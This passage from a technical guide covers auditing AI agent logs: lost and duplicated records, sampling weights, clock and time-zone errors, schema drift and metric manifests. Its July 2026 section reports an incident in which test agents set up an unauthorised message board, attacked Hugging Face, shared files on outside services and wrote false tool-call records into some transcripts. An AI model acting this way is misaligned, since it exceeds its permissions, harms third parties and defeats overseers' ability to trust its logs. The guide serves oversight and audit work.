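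**Full buffers** are a third cause. A buffer holds records that arrive faster than the next system can process them. Once full, it must discard records or make the sender wait. Over roughly three and a half hours, Cloudflare (2024), which handles web traffic for other companies, lost about 55% of the logs it would normally have sent to customers. A blank configuration triggered a safeguard meant to prevent losses, which forwarded every customer's logs instead of only those that customers had asked for. Engineers corrected the configuration in under five minutes, but the safeguard had already started creating about 40 times the usual number of buffers, which overwhelmed the system. Cloudflare had built limits against such an overload but hadn't configured them.

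If the 500,000 March runs were spread evenly over the month, a loss of that size would remove about 1,300 runs and five unapproved actions. The rate would stay at 0.40%, but the company could no longer show, for example, that no refund above €1,000 went out without approval.

Retried uploads produce duplicates. The collector, the program that receives and stores the records, may save a batch but fail to confirm this to the harness. The harness can't distinguish this from a real loss, so it correctly sends the batch again. If 400 records of unapproved actions arrived twice and the auditor counted rows, the calculated rate would be 0.48%. Counting distinct runs avoids this error.

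Some gaps are part of the design. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can export the output of certain tools, but only from calls that succeed, so a failed call leaves no output record. Claude Code also shortens values above 60 kilobytes by default, but it marks each cut and gives the original length, so an auditor knows that something is missing. If a company uses a script to provide the login details for its collector and the script fails, the collector receives nothing from the session until the script works again, and the archive looks as if nobody had used the agent.

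### Making gaps visible

Engineers can't prevent every loss, but they can make most losses detectable with a few extra fields and records.

| Remedy | What it reveals | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence number within each run | A record lost from the middle of a run | Records lost from the end, or a whole lost run |
| Start and end records | A run that crashed or lost its ending | A run whose start record never arrived |
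| Unique event identifier | A record stored twice | An event that nobody recorded |
| Heartbeat with a count | A silent harness, or whole runs lost in transit | Events the harness never wrote down |
| Separate times for event and receipt | Records that arrived late | A wrong clock on the machine that wrote them |

The €84.50 refund was event 14 in its run. If the archive holds events 13 and 15 but not 14, one record is missing. If the archive stops at 14, the auditor can't tell whether anything followed unless an end record gives the run's last event number.

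Suppose the March archive has 500,000 start records but only 498,500 end records, and 2,000 runs are known to include an unapproved action. Any of the 1,500 runs without an end record could also include one, so the rate could be anywhere from 0.40% to 0.70%. The short entry that the harness writes before each request narrows this range, provided the harness waits for the collector to confirm the entry before sending the request. If 30 of the 1,500 runs end with an unapproved request and no answer, the count is between 2,000 and 2,030, and the rate is at most 0.41%. The payment system's log can probably show whether those 30 requests were carried out. Waiting for confirmation slows the agent down, so it makes sense only for tools that can change something outside the run.

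Sequence numbers cannot reliably order events if the counter restarts. In Cowork, an agent in Anthropic's desktop app, each event carries a number that increases within its session. But a session can stop when a task sits idle or the app restarts. According to Anthropic, a resumed session keeps its identifier but restarts its numbering, so a later event can have the same number as an earlier one, or a lower number. Anthropic advises sorting by time first and using the number only to order events that share a time.

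That advice gives a sensible order, but an auditor could still delete real events when removing duplicates. If a run records events 1 to 14, stops, and then resumes with six more events numbered from 1, a query that keeps one record per run and event number would delete six real events. The harness can avoid this by saving its counter outside the container or by adding a second number that increases with each restart.

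The event identifier is a safer way to remove duplicates, but the harness has to create it before the first upload and reuse it every time it retries the upload. If the collector assigns identifiers on arrival, two copies of the same record get different ones. A stable identifier also distinguishes a duplicate record from a retried refund, where each attempt has its own record.

None of these fields helps if a whole run disappears, because no surviving record points to it. To detect such a loss, each harness can send a heartbeat, a short message at a fixed interval with the number of records it has written so far. It keeps sending them when idle, so an idle harness can be distinguished from a broken one. At 20 records per run, the March heartbeats would show that 10,000,000 records had been written. If the archive held 9,974,000, about 26,000 would be missing, roughly the size of the Cloudflare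 loss. A running total works better than a count for each minute because, if one heartbeat is lost, the next total still includes the records it reported. The heartbeats should also take a different route from the records, or the same overload could remove both.

### Two times for every event

OpenTelemetry's *Logs Data Model* has one field for the time an event occurred and another for the time it was observed. When a collector picks up an event from another system, the observed time comes from the collector's own clock.

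The auditor needs the time of each run to decide which month it belongs to, and the time its record reached the archive to see what the company could have known when it ran its query. Suppose the records of 3,000 runs from 31 March, with 60 unapproved actions, reached the archive a few days late. A company that ran its query on the morning of 1 April would have found 1,940 unapproved actions in 497,000 runs, or 0.39%. An auditor running the same query in 2027 would find 2,000 in 500,000, or 0.40%.

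With both times on record, the auditor can exclude records that arrived after the original query, reproduce the 0.39%, and then add the late records to get the complete figure. Without the time of receipt, the discrepancy would look like an error or an alteration. The company should store the query time with the result, and preferably wait a few days after the end of the month before running the query.

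When a format has room for only one timestamp, OpenTelemetry recommends using the event time if there is one and the observed time otherwise. This is fine for a dashboard, but in an archive it mixes two kinds of time in one column, and an auditor can't separate them later.

Timestamps from two machines show which event came first only if they differ by more than the clocks might. Suppose that for 40 of the 6,000 approved actions, the approval service recorded the approval half a second after the payment system recorded the action. If the clocks can differ by a second, these times don't show which came first. An auditor who treated all 40 approvals as late would count 2,040 unapproved actions, or 0.41%, instead of 2,000.

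The approval certainly came before the payment request if the request contained the approval's identifier, because the harness couldn't have sent an identifier that didn't exist yet. This works only if the approval service creates the identifier when the person approves. If the service creates it when the harness asks for approval, the harness could send it before the person answers, or even after they refuse.

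Time zones can cause more errors than inaccurate clocks. Suppose the approval service recorded Berlin local time without the time zone, while the payment system used UTC, the international standard. An auditor who subtracts one hour from every approval gets the right times until 29 March 2026, when most of Europe moved its clocks forward. After that, each approval appears an hour later than it was. If people usually approve within a few minutes of the action, nearly three days of approvals would seem to come too late. About 580 approved actions would look unapproved, raising the rate to 0.52%. Recording all times in UTC avoids this.

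### Sampling

Unlike a crash, sampling leaves out records on purpose, and the auditor can correct for it if the company kept the right information.

Many companies keep every run that had an error, because engineers want to study those runs, but keep only some of the rest. Suppose the invented company did this in March, keeping all 50,000 runs with an error and 1 in 20 of the other 450,000. An unapproved irreversible action occurred in 1,200 of the runs with an error and in 800 of the others. The sample would hold about 40 of those 800.

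| | Runs stored | Unapproved runs stored | Weight | Runs after weighting | Unapproved runs after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With an error | 50,000 | 1,200 | 1 | 50,000 | 1,200 |
| Without an error | 22,500 | 40 | 20 | 450,000 | 800 |
| All | 72,500 | 1,240 | | 500,000 | 2,000 |

An auditor who simply divides the stored counts gets 1,240 / 72,500, or 1.71%, more than four times the true rate. Runs with errors make up 10% of all runs but 69% of the stored ones, and they have a much higher rate of unapproved actions.

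Weighting each record by the inverse of its sampling probability corrects this. A run with a 1 in 20 chance of being archived counts as 20 runs, and a run that was certain to be archived counts as one. The weighted counts are 2,000 and 500,000, which gives 0.40% again.

The 40 is an average, though. Another draw might have caught 34 or 46 of the 800 runs, and each run caught adds 20 to the estimate. The weighted rate would fall between 0.35% and 0.45% in about 95% of draws, so an auditor can't confirm a count of exactly 2,000 from this archive.

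As with full transcripts, it makes more sense to keep all 8,000 runs with an irreversible action and sample the other 492,000. If the company sampled 1 in 20 of those, it would store 32,600 runs, less than half as many, and the count of 2,000 would be exact. Keeping every start record would make the total of 500,000 exact too. But if "irreversible" were defined more broadly, the first count would again be an estimate.

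Either rule requires the system to wait until a run ends before deciding whether to keep it, since an error or an irreversible action could still occur before then. The system has to buffer the run's records until that point, and a long run can fill the buffer.

The company should store the sampling probability with each record, not just in a document, because engineers change sampling rates. Suppose they lowered the rate for runs without an error from 1 in 20 to 1 in 50 halfway through March. The sample would then include 11,250 of these runs from the first half of the month, about 20 of them unapproved, and 4,500 from the second half, about 8 of them unapproved. An auditor who weighted all of these runs by 20 would get 1,760 / 365,000, or 0.48%. With the probability in each record, the auditor would weight the later runs by 50 and get 0.40%.

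OpenTelemetry's *TraceState Handling*, a specification still in development, provides a compact way to do this. Each trace, a set of linked records that could cover one run, has a random number between 0 and 2⁵⁶. The system keeps the trace if the number is at least as high as a threshold T, so the probability of keeping it is

p = (2⁵⁶ − T) / 2⁵⁶,

and each stored record stands for 1/p records. The specification calls 1/p the "adjusted count". In its example, the record contains the threshold "c", which is 12 in the base-16 system. The threshold is therefore 12/16 of the maximum, the system keeps 25% of traces, and each stands for four. A sampler that follows the related rules must record the threshold that matches the probability it used.

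All components can use the same random number for a run, so that they keep or drop its records together. Otherwise, sampling could ruin the March metric. If the harness and the approval service each kept 1 in 20 records independently, about 19 of every 20 approved actions in the harness log would look unapproved because their approval records had been dropped.

Weights can't correct for a group that had no chance of being stored. If the harness never recorded runs shorter than a second, an auditor can't estimate from the stored runs how many there were. Weights also can't correct for accidental losses, because nobody knows the probability that a crash would remove a particular record.

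### Estimating what neither log contains

Comparing two logs of the same events gives an estimate of how many events are missing from both. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. They mark and release one catch, then check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose the auditor looks at every March action that changed something in another system, whether or not it was irreversible. The harness log contains 9,500 such actions, the tools' own logs contain 9,000, and 8,900 appear in both. The harness log therefore holds 8,900 of the 9,000 actions that the tools recorded, or 98.9%. If it holds the same share of all actions, the total is

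N = n₁ × n₂ / m = 9,500 × 9,000 / 8,900 ≈ 9,607.

The two logs together contain 9,600 different actions, and an estimated seven more are missing from both. By this estimate, the harness log is 98.9% complete and the tool logs are 93.7%.

The harness log is missing about 107 actions. If these resemble the logged ones, the number of unapproved irreversible actions would rise from 2,000 to about 2,022, and the rate would stay at 0.40%. If all 107 were irreversible, unapproved and in separate runs, the rate would be 0.42%.

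The formula assumes that the logs miss events independently, so that an action missing from one is no more likely than any other to be missing from the other. In practice, this often fails:

- **Shared outages.** If both logs pass through one collector and it loses 300 actions from both, the three counts stay the same. The formula still gives 9,607 when the real total is 9,907.
- **Actions outside both logs.** If an agent used a tool that neither log covers, the formula can't detect it.
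- **Logs that complement each other.** If one log mostly records successes and the other mostly records failures, few actions appear in both, and the estimate is too high.
- **Failed matches.** If 100 actions are in both logs but their identifiers don't match, the auditor finds an overlap of 8,800 and estimates 9,716 actions.

Another common problem is that some kinds of action are harder to record than others. Suppose the 9,500, 9,000 and 8,900 break down like this:

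| | Harness log | Tool logs | Both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds and emails | 8,000 | 8,000 | 7,950 | 8,050 |
| File deletions | 1,500 | 1,000 | 950 | 1,579 |
| Sum | 9,500 | 9,000 | 8,900 | 9,629 |

Estimating each kind of action separately gives a total of 9,629, with about 29 actions missing from both logs instead of seven. Nearly all of the missing actions are file deletions. An auditor should therefore apply the formula to each kind of action separately and treat the result as a minimum if the logs share any equipment. The estimate is a poor substitute for sequence numbers and heartbeats, which count losses directly, but it works on old logs that have neither.

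### The July 2026 transcripts

In July 2026, investigators faced most of these problems at once. OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test had set up an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) used transcripts and a copy of the board to reconstruct the events for METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations.

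The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI told the investigators that it couldn't reconstruct these with the time and computing power available. The investigators looked for moments when an agent had learned the real time, for example by running a command that prints the date, and spaced the steps evenly between these moments. If an agent saw the time at 10:00 and again 40 steps later at 10:20, step 10 was assigned to 10:05. If step 9 alone had taken 15 minutes, step 10 would really have happened at about 10:16.

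Wijk and colleagues tested the method by hiding known times one by one and estimating each from the others. Over about 139,000 tests, the median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The worst was off by about nine hours. Known times tend to occur close together, so the test mostly covered stretches where estimation is easy. Wijk and colleagues warn that errors elsewhere may reach hours. OpenAI also supplied exact times for 20 actions. The investigators' times were accurate to within seconds for the ten actions they had read directly from transcripts, and to within a few minutes for the ten they had interpolated.

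That is accurate enough to show which day the agents turned to Hugging Face, but it wouldn't be enough for the March figure, where an approval may come only seconds before a refund. Even in July, one apparent case of transcript tampering was dated before the board was founded. The investigators think that the time was wrong, the transcript was out of order, or the case wasn't tampering.

Missing transcripts were a bigger problem at first. OpenAI initially provided about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, the investigators drew messages from the board at random and searched for the agents that wrote them. Of 15 messages about the attack, they could trace only three to a transcript, although OpenAI later found six. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and traced 25% of them. Allowing for some missed matches, the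 first set held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

After OpenAI added more transcripts, the investigators had about 1,300. They sampled another 100 messages and traced 93 to the exact action that produced them. For six more they found the agent but not the action, and for one they found neither. Their more detailed breakdown adds up to 101, probably because a message from a background script appears in two categories.

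Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in the final set wrote well over 95% of the board's messages. With 99 successes in 100, the true share could plausibly be as low as about 95%, so this sample alone doesn't quite support "well over".

The check measures how many of the board's messages came from agents in the transcript set, but not how much the agents communicated elsewhere. OpenAI estimates that the board held at least 95% of the unauthorised communication through the software that hosted it, but investigators also saw agents exchange files on outside services. Most of the added transcripts came from a search for the board's address. An agent that joined the attack without using the board could therefore be missing from both sources, and the two-source formula fails for such agents.

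Container resets had erased parts of many transcripts. In one case, an agent saw messages on the board that it had no memory of sending, because a reset had returned its memory to an earlier state. The investigators used a separate method to estimate that resets removed 3–4% of the agents' activity after the agents had found the board. Because of the resets and transcripts that ended too early, the data contain only a bit over 90% of the board activity. The resets came in waves, two of the largest around midnight before the attack on 11 July, so the gaps in those hours are probably larger than average.

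The agents also tried to understand the resets. One set up a heartbeat, a program that regularly wrote to the board, so that others could tell from when the messages stopped when its container had reset.

A false record can pass a completeness check, because the check counts it as present. Over 7% of the transcripts contained false records of tool calls, though all the cases the investigators found were small-scale. OpenAI states that none of the manipulation attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors read.

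The two organisations also describe the fate of an earlier message board differently. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI switched to a fresh installation of the hosting software on 6 July, and OpenAI attested that the switch had erased all messages on that board. OpenAI writes in its technical report that it took the old installation offline on 5 July and "preserved its storage", and that the rebuilt one came online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July.

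Both accounts can be true if the agents found an empty board while OpenAI kept a copy of the old one. OpenAI's table of events fits this reading because it gives dates for posts made before the rebuild, the first at 17:06 UTC on 12 May, but those dates could also come from other logs. The investigators saw only one transcript from before the switch, so they couldn't have checked.

The sources disagree even about when the new board started. OpenAI puts the first entry at 16:01 UTC on 8 July, while Wijk and colleagues say that an agent started the main board at 23:00. The board's messages were directory names, and that agent had discovered about seven hours earlier that it could create directories. OpenAI is probably counting from the first test directory, while Wijk and colleagues are counting from the first message meant for other agents. Anyone who migrates or rebuilds a log store should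 record when the old one stopped, where its contents are and which event marks the start of the new one.

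## Changes in log format and field meaning

Schema drift is a change over time in the fields of a record or in what they mean. If engineers change the record format partway through March, a rate computed from that month's events can be wrong even when the archive holds every event in the right order.

| Change | Example | What an old query does |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers rename or remove a field | "approval" becomes "authorization" | Finds nothing under the old name |
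| Engineers change a field's type or unit | A duration switches from milliseconds to nanoseconds | Stops with an error, or returns a number of the wrong size |
| A field keeps its name but changes its meaning | "approved" starts to include automatic approvals | Returns a plausible number |

A renamed field is easy to notice because the old name disappears from the records on a certain date. Many unit changes are also easy to spot. Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026) reports that an OpenTelemetry component that times web requests switched from milliseconds to nanoseconds in spring 2026, so a 200-millisecond request now appears as 200,000,000 instead of 200.

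A change in a field's type can be harder to notice. Suppose that from 16 March the harness wrote the text "false" instead of the logical value false. Python treats any non-empty text as true, so a query that didn't check the type would count every later action as approved. If the actions were spread evenly over the month, the query would find only 1,000 unapproved actions, or 0.20%.

A change in a field's meaning is the hardest to detect, because the field is still present, its type is right and its values look normal. Suppose the automatic policy check mentioned earlier began setting "approved" to true on 16 March instead of in June, and did so for 600 of the 1,000 actions that no person approved in the second half of the month. The query would count 1,400 unapproved actions for March and return 0.28%. The rate would seem to fall from 0.40% in the first half to 0.16% in the second, and the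 company might conclude that the agent had improved. An auditor could find the 600 actions by looking for approvals without a person's account, but only if the approval service recorded the account.

In a real case from July 2026, an OpenTelemetry component stopped reporting processor use for each core and started reporting one combined value under the same name, "system.cpu.utilization", according to Datadog. An alert meant to catch a single overloaded core could therefore stop working. The label that identified the core also disappeared, which gave engineers at least one clue to the change, whereas the approval field in the example offers none.

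### The renamed approval field

Suppose instead that on 16 March the engineers rename "approval" to "authorization" without updating the query. Half of the 8,000 irreversible actions happen after the change, including 3,000 of the 6,000 approved ones. The result depends on which name the query uses and how it treats a missing field.

| Query | Counted as unapproved | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reads both names | 2,000 | 0.40% |
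| Reads the old name and treats a missing field as "no approval" | 5,000 | 1.00% |
| Reads the new name and treats a missing field as "no approval" | 5,000 | 1.00% |
| Reads the old name and counts only an explicit "no" | 1,000 | 0.20% |

The old query miscounts the 3,000 approved runs from the second half of March, and a query that reads only the new field name miscounts the 3,000 from the first half. Both queries return 1.00%, so an auditor comparing them might take the match as confirmation that the figure is correct.

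None of these queries produces an error. Fngi (2026) warns in *Day 29｜展望* that a dashboard can silently lose part of its data in this way, and recommends checking regularly that it still covers the data it should. For the March records, a daily check of the share containing the approval field would show a drop from 100% to zero on 16 March.

In practice, the change rarely happens everywhere at once. Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, describes one service that has upgraded and another that still uses the old names, so a query captures only one of them. If the invented company updated its servers over a week, both names would appear on the same days. The auditor would then need the schema version in each record, because the date wouldn't show which format applies.

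### OpenTelemetry's changing conventions

OpenTelemetry publishes field names and meanings as "semantic conventions". Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* lists changes to the conventions for generative AI in every release from 1.37 to 1.41. These are the main ones for someone reading old agent records:

| Version | Change since the previous version |
|---|---|
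| 1.37 | "gen_ai.provider.name" replaces "gen_ai.system"; new structure for the chat history |
| 1.38 | New fields for tool definitions and the details of tool calls |
| 1.39 | New conventions for MCP, a protocol that connects agents to tools |
| 1.40 | New fields for cached tokens; guidance on counting input tokens for Anthropic's models |
| 1.41 | Separate definitions for remote and local agents; a field for reasoning tokens |

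The simplest of these changes is the new name for the provider field, but OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* reference page shows that the value for the company xAI also changed, from "xai" to "x_ai". An auditor who renamed the field in old records and then searched for "x_ai" would miss every xAI call logged under the old convention.

Version 1.36 recorded the chat history as one event per message. Version 1.37 combined the messages into three fields, for the system instructions, the input and the output, because long conversations had produced many small events that were hard to query. To match, stephentoub (2025) proposed updating Microsoft's library for AI applications so that it recorded messages in span tags instead of logs. A company that archived its logs but not its spans would have stopped archiving messages when it upgraded.

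Before version 1.41, one definition covered all calls to agents. Libraries were supposed to label a call "CLIENT", but could use "INTERNAL" for an agent that ran inside the same program. Version 1.41 defines the two cases separately. If a library had labelled its local agents "CLIENT" and then corrected the label to "INTERNAL", a query that counted "CLIENT" runs would stop counting their runs, although the agents behaved as before.

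OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* tells libraries that follow version 1.36 or earlier to keep doing so by default, in order to protect existing queries. To get the newer fields, a user has to set the variable OTEL_SEMCONV_STABILITY_OPT_IN to "gen_ai_latest_experimental". Two copies of the same program can therefore write different formats on the same day, so the manifest should record the variable's value. It should also record the library's version, because "latest" means the latest version that the installed library supports. OpenTelemetry's page on agent spans is inconsistent about the default, giving it as 1.36.0 or earlier in one sentence and 1.34.0 or earlier in another.

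Other conventions can change with a routine upgrade. OpenTelemetry (2026) announced that version 3.0 of its logging add-on for Java would adopt newer conventions for databases, code and messaging by default. Searching the company's own code won't always reveal such a change. Traceloop's migration guide for the logging library OpenLLMetry lists a constant that kept its name in the code while the text it writes to the records changed.

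### Are the conventions stable?

OpenTelemetry's own pages don't support the claim in Shah (2026), *OpenTelemetry GenAI Semantic Conventions*, that the project stabilised the conventions in June 2026. The pages gave the status as "Development" in April. Datadog reports that in June, version 1.42 moved the conventions to a separate repository so that they could change on a separate schedule, and left only stubs in the old one. Shah may have mistaken this move for a promotion to stable status.

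The reference page now marks every current generative AI field as moved and none as stable. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that on 21 August the new repository still had the "Development" label and no official release. Companies can use these conventions but should expect further changes before September 2027.

The move has also made it harder to identify which version a record follows. OpenTelemetry normally gives each version of its conventions a web address, the schema URL, which programs can include in their records. In June 2026, the introduction to the new repository had only the word "TODO" under the heading "Schema URL". A company that adopts conventions from an unreleased repository should therefore record the exact commit and keep a copy of the definitions. The old page is unsuitable as a reference because, according to OpenTelemetry's *Moved* notice, nobody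 maintains it any more.

### Cached tokens counted twice

A change in what a token count includes can distort a sum. Providers often cache the start of a prompt so that the model doesn't have to process it again, and they charge less for the cached tokens. Some providers include cached tokens in the input total, while others report them separately. Under OpenTelemetry's rule, "gen_ai.usage.input_tokens" should include cached tokens, and a library should add the parts together if the provider gives no total.

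In an example from Greptime, a model call has 2,841 input tokens, including 1,523 from the cache. Suppose a company's old logging library left cached tokens out of the input field, so an analyst wrote a query that adds the cached-token field to the input field. The company then upgrades to a library that follows OpenTelemetry's rule.

| | Input field | Cached field | Sum in the query |
|---|---|---|---|
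| Before the upgrade | 1,318 | 1,523 | 2,841 |
| After the upgrade | 2,841 | 1,523 | 4,364 |

The second sum is 54% too high. The March rate doesn't depend on token counts, but a published cost per run would. *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* (Holloran, 2026) recommends converting token counts to a single definition before they reach a dashboard. An auditor also needs the provider's original numbers, in case that conversion was wrong.

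An auditor can sometimes tell from the values which meaning applies. Before the upgrade, the cached field was larger than the input field, which would be impossible if the input field included cached tokens. But for a call with 2,000 uncached and 800 cached tokens, the logged values fit either meaning, and the auditor can tell which applies only from the library's version.

### Rules for changing a schema

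The company can prevent most of these problems with a version number and a registry. Every record carries its schema version, such as "agent-events/3" in the refund record. The registry lists every field the company has ever used, along with its type, unit and meaning, the component that sets it, and the versions in which it appeared. Engineers can mark a field as retired but can never delete its entry. OpenTelemetry, for example, still lists the retired field "gen_ai.system" on its reference page, with the name of the field that replaced it.

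**A new meaning should get a new name.** If the engineers want to record automatic approvals, they should keep "approved" for approvals by people and add "policy_approved" for automatic ones. An old query will then miss the automatic approvals, which is easy to notice and fix, instead of silently mixing the two kinds.

Backward compatibility means that new code can read old records, as an auditor's program must in September 2027. Forward compatibility means that old code can read new records. The company needed this on 16 March, when its old query ran on records with the renamed field.

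Apache Avro and Protocol Buffers, two widely used formats for structured data, have rules that let new software read old data and old software read new data. Avro stores data with the schema used to write it and matches fields by name. Protocol Buffers identifies each field by a number in its binary format, so engineers can rename a field but must never give a retired number to a new one.

| Change | Avro | Protocol Buffers (binary) |
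|---|---|---|
| Add a field | Old code ignores it; new code needs a default value for old records | Old code ignores it; new code sees it as absent in old records |
| Rename a field | New code can list the old name as an alias; old code uses its default or stops | Both can read it, because the number stays the same |
| Change milliseconds to nanoseconds | Nothing detects it if the type stays the same | Nothing detects it if the type stays the same |
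| Change what "approved" means | Nothing detects it | Nothing detects it |

A program can enforce some of these rules before a release. tianpan.co's *Your Span Names Are an Undocumented API* (2026) describes how to use Weaver, an OpenTelemetry tool, to compare two versions of a registry and block a breaking change unless the engineers have raised the version number and planned the migration. That check cannot detect a change made in the code but not in the registry, so it also makes sense to test the records the code actually writes. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents write the logging code for a framework, Weaver checks the resulting telemetry, and engineers review the work. Checking the telemetry with Weaver can find a wrong name or type.

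### Keeping "missing" apart from "no"

The rate of 1.00% came from a query that treated a missing approval field as a refusal. A safer query would report the 8,000 irreversible actions as 3,000 approved, 1,000 not approved and 4,000 with no approval field. The analyst would see at once that something was wrong and, even without finding the new field, could say that the rate was between 0.20% and 1.00%.

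Some tools make it easy to mistake a missing value for false. In the proto3 version of Protocol Buffers, a true-or-false field reads as false when it is absent, unless the engineers declared it optional. An Avro default of false has the same effect. A field with named values is safer, with "not recorded" as the default and separate values for "approved", "refused" and "not requested".

In a SQL database, a search for records where "approved" equals false skips records in which the field is empty, but a search that first replaces empty values with false includes them. Two analysts could therefore report 0.20% and 1.00% from the same table, each using a query that looks reasonable.

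A field can also go missing because someone changed a default. Version 1.42 of OpenTelemetry's conventions made the network address of the other machine optional in two measurements of web connections, so its absence after an upgrade may only mean that nobody switched it on. Token counts can be missing too, because OpenTelemetry tells libraries to omit a count they can't obtain efficiently instead of guessing. A query that treats a missing count as zero would show the call as having used no tokens.

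### Translating old records or rewriting them

A company with records in several formats can translate them each time someone reads them, or rewrite the whole archive in the newest format. For audits, it should keep the originals and translate them when someone reads them.

OpenTelemetry's *Telemetry Schemas* describes a system of this kind. Each record carries its schema URL, and the program that reads it applies the changes between that version and the one it needs. Published schema files never change. The program translates one version at a time, so each new format requires only one new translator. If the invented company changed its format every month, it would have 18 versions by the time of the audit and need 17 translators, compared with 153 for direct translation between every pair of versions in one direction.

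The translation files turned out to be too limited. OpenTelemetry's *Schema File Format 1.1.0* covers renamed fields, events and measurements, and can split one measurement into several. It cannot express a changed unit, a changed meaning or the move from "xai" to "x_ai". OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Convention Schema v2*, a proposal the project accepted in May 2026, ends the publication of these files. The stated reasons are that few people used them, they left out many kinds of upgrade, and the project had no infrastructure for testing them. Weaver can list the differences between two versions in under a second, but the company still has to write and test the translators for its own records.

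Some translations can't be reversed. If engineers merged "approved_by_person" and "policy_approved" into one field called "approved" and rewrote the archive, nobody could recover which approvals came from people. A bug in the translator can do the same damage. Suppose 100 of the 2,000 unapproved actions went ahead after a person had refused them, and a faulty translator turned "refused" into "approved". The rate of unapproved actions would fall to 0.38%. The company could correct this by fixing the translator and running it again only if it had kept the original records.

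Event-sourced systems face the same choice. They store every change as an event and replay the events to compute the current state, such as an account balance. Translating old events as they are read, which software engineers call "upcasting", leaves history intact, but the old translators have to keep working for as long as anyone reads those events, and each replay takes a little longer. Rewriting the stored events makes the reading code simpler and faster, which can matter for a system that replays events all day. That speed matters less for an auditor, who may read the March archive only a few times. If translating a record took 10 microseconds, translating all ten million March records would take 100 seconds.

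A company that also wants fast queries can keep the original records and store a translated copy beside them. The copy takes up another 10 gigabytes. It should include the translator's version and each original record's identifier, so that an auditor can compare each translated record with its original. Overwriting the originals would change their hashes, and a later check for tampering couldn't distinguish the rewrite from a forgery without further evidence.

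Some companies translate records before they reach the archive. Honeycomb documents an OpenTelemetry component that reads each record's schema URL and renames fields in transit. The archive then never receives the original unless the company stores a copy first. Datadog reports that several OpenTelemetry components now skip a faulty processing instruction by default instead of stopping. Records keep arriving, but some may be untranslated, so a program that reads the archive should stop when it finds an unknown schema version.

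### Testing on old records

The best protection against a broken translator is a small set of old records for which someone has already worked out the query's correct answer. Engineers run the query on these records before every release of the harness, the logging library or the query itself, and hold the release if the answer changes.

The set for the March figure could contain 20 runs, ten in the format used before 16 March and ten in the later one. In each group, three runs have an approved irreversible action, one has an unapproved one and six have none. The correct count is two runs with an unapproved irreversible action. The old query would return five, because it would find one in the first group and count all four irreversible actions in the second, so the test would have exposed the fault before anyone published the 1.00% figure.

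A person should work out the expected answers by reading the records. If the engineers save whatever the current query returns, the test will preserve any mistake already in the query. The test records should include awkward cases, such as a refused approval, a call that timed out, a test run and a record with a missing field. Real records are better than invented ones because they contain oddities nobody would think to invent, but the engineers should replace any personal data before using them.

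Testing old records won't detect a change in what new ones mean. If the policy check started setting "approved" on 16 March, all the records stored before then would still pass. To catch the change, the engineers need to create events with a known outcome. Before each release, they could have an agent issue a €30 refund on a dummy account without anyone approving it, then inspect the new record. If the record is marked "approved", the meaning of the field has changed.

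## Versioning the metric itself

The published rate can change even if every field keeps its name and meaning, because someone may edit the query, the list of excluded runs or the definition of "irreversible". A company that versions its harness and schema should therefore version its metrics too.

### A manifest for the 0.40%

Seven things fix a metric: the population, the time window, the exclusions, the formula, the code, the classifier or human rubric that labels the records, and the date on which the code read the data. The company's published sentence gives only part of the formula. A manifest for the March figure supplies the rest:

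```json
{
  "metric": "unapproved-irreversible-runs/1",
  "result": {"unapproved_runs": 2000, "all_runs": 500000, "published": "0.40%"},
  "published_on": "2026-04-08",
  "data_read_at": "2026-04-08T06:00:00Z",
  "population": "all runs by the company's agents",
  "window": {"field": "run_started_at", "from": "2026-03-01T00:00:00Z", "before": "2026-04-01T00:00:00Z"},
  "exclusions": [{"rule": "run_type is test", "runs": 20000, "decided_by": "staff-114", "decided_on": "2026-03-30"}],
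  "formula": "runs with at least one irreversible action that no person approved beforehand / all runs",
  "definitions": {"irreversible": "irreversible-actions/4", "approval": "human-approval/1"},
  "classifier": {"model": "action-classifier-2026-02", "prompt": "sha256:5e0c...", "verdicts": "sha256:b7d1..."},
  "code": {"commit": "9c41e7d", "environment": "sha256:20fa..."},
  "replaces": null
}
```

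Some of these entries affect the counts in small ways that are easy to miss. If the window used Berlin time instead of UTC, it would gain about 670 runs from the last hour of 28 February and lose about 1,340 from the last two hours of 31 March, because the clocks changed in between. The formula has to specify that every run counts equally, since averaging customer by customer would repeat the weighting problem in Reinhart and Rogoff's growth figures. The commit shows whether the query read both the old and new names of the approval field.

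Nobody should edit a manifest after publication. If any entry changes, the company writes a new manifest with a new version number and puts the old manifest's identifier under "replaces".

### What the data showed on publication day

If each record stores both when the event happened and when it was recorded, an auditor can exclude records that arrived after publication on 8 April 2026. The auditor can also exclude later corrections, as long as engineers add them instead of overwriting the originals.

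Suppose in May 2026 an engineer discovers that 10,000 of the March runs marked "customer" were load tests, and that 100 of them included an unapproved irreversible action. The engineer adds a correction record for each run, with the new label and the date in May. The auditor can then pick any date and use the latest version of each record the archive held at that time.

| Question | Events from | Recorded by | Result |
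|---|---|---|---|
| What did the archive show on publication day? | March 2026 | 8 April 2026 | 2,000 / 500,000 = 0.40% |
| What does it show about March now? | March 2026 | September 2027 | 1,900 / 490,000 = 0.39% |

If the engineer had overwritten the labels, the auditor could calculate only the 0.39% figure and could not tell whether the company had miscounted in April or received new information in May.

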